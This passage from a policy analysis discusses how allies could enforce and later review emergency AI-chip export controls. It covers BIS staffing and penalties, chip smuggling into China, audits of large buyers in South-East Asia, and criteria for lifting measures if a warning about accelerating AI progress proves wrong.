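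Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects that one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is on the US Entity List. Aivres can legally buy advanced chips without a licence because a sale inside the United States is not an export. A ban imposed on 4 February would leave that gap open unless its drafters dealt with it.

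### Who would enforce the controls

The enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 299 positions and $122 million in the 2026 budget year. Its agents were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). In July, the head of BIS told Congress that the unit's resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions and $301 million (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65.

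Even fewer people do checks abroad. There were 11 export control officers in foreign regions in 2025, according to an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), though this is presumably a narrower category than Kessler's 25. The bureau's officers made just over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in the 2024 budget year. If 11 people did them all, each would have made about one every two working days, which leaves little time to count the chips in a large data centre.

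BIS's penalties have grown faster than its staff. They totaled $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the toolmaker Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. A fine of twice the value of the goods should worry a listed company with a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter a shell company that can disappear before the case reaches court.

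Even if Congress granted the whole request, BIS would have to recruit, clear and train the new agents. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, and the lack of one makes this harder. Smugglers adapt much faster. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, they brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Epoch AI. Allies should therefore assume that they will enforce the first year's controls with roughly the staff they have on the day of the warning.

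With so few people, investigators would make the best use of the first two weeks by auditing the largest recent buyers. They could ask Nvidia and the server makers for a list of every large delivery to South-East Asia in the previous year, then ask the host governments to help count the hardware on site. Ten such visits could cover more computing power than hundreds of parcel inspections. This work depends more on Singapore and Malaysia than on the chip-producing allies, so the named contacts should include Singaporean and Malaysian officials.

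### If the warning proves wrong

Joint measures could all have the same first review date, say 2 May, with the temporary ones lapsing that day unless each government renewed them. If the measures worked, AI progress would slow, and reviewers would struggle to distinguish that slowdown from evidence that the warning had been false.

Governments would need evidence that is not distorted by the measures themselves, and the best would come from inside the companies. A developer could give AI agents to some research teams and withhold them from others with similar projects, then compare how long the work took. If research were paused, governments could let a small supervised group continue so that this comparison could be made. Records from before the warning would also help. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been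 doubling about every month. If use had risen that steeply for half a year before the warning while the company's models improved no faster than before, the agents would be a poor explanation for any acceleration.

A warning can also be partly wrong. If progress did speed up, but because of better human research or a sudden increase in new chips, the allies could end the emergency limits on training and keep the reporting duties. If nothing unusual happened, they should lift every measure they adopted because of the warning, and judge the older controls on China by their original reasons.

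The nearest precedent for lifting a control by agreement is discouraging. In 2025 the United States suspended its ownership rule for the Entity List in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, without finding that the companies covered had become less dangerous. If allies lifted a joint measure that way, their own exporters could reasonably ask whether the danger had ever been real. A joint technical panel could instead publish its conclusion about the danger before any bargaining with Beijing begins.

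Laws are harder to undo than regulations. McGuire welcomes the AI Overwatch bill's curb on Blackwell sales to China as protection against backsliding, but for at least 18 months the curb would also prevent officials from correcting a mistake.

Lifting a control may not bring the trade back. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume in July 2025, China restricted the imports, and sales did not recover. ASML's sales to China might not recover either if Chinese factories spent a year qualifying domestic machines. While the evidence is uncertain, it is therefore safer to use measures that can be lifted without lasting effects, such as a hold on cloud contracts or a pause in training.

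Allies would also need to lift a joint control on the same day. If the Netherlands lifted its control a month before Japan, ASML could sign the first new contracts while Nikon waited for a licence. Japan would then be more reluctant to join another joint control.
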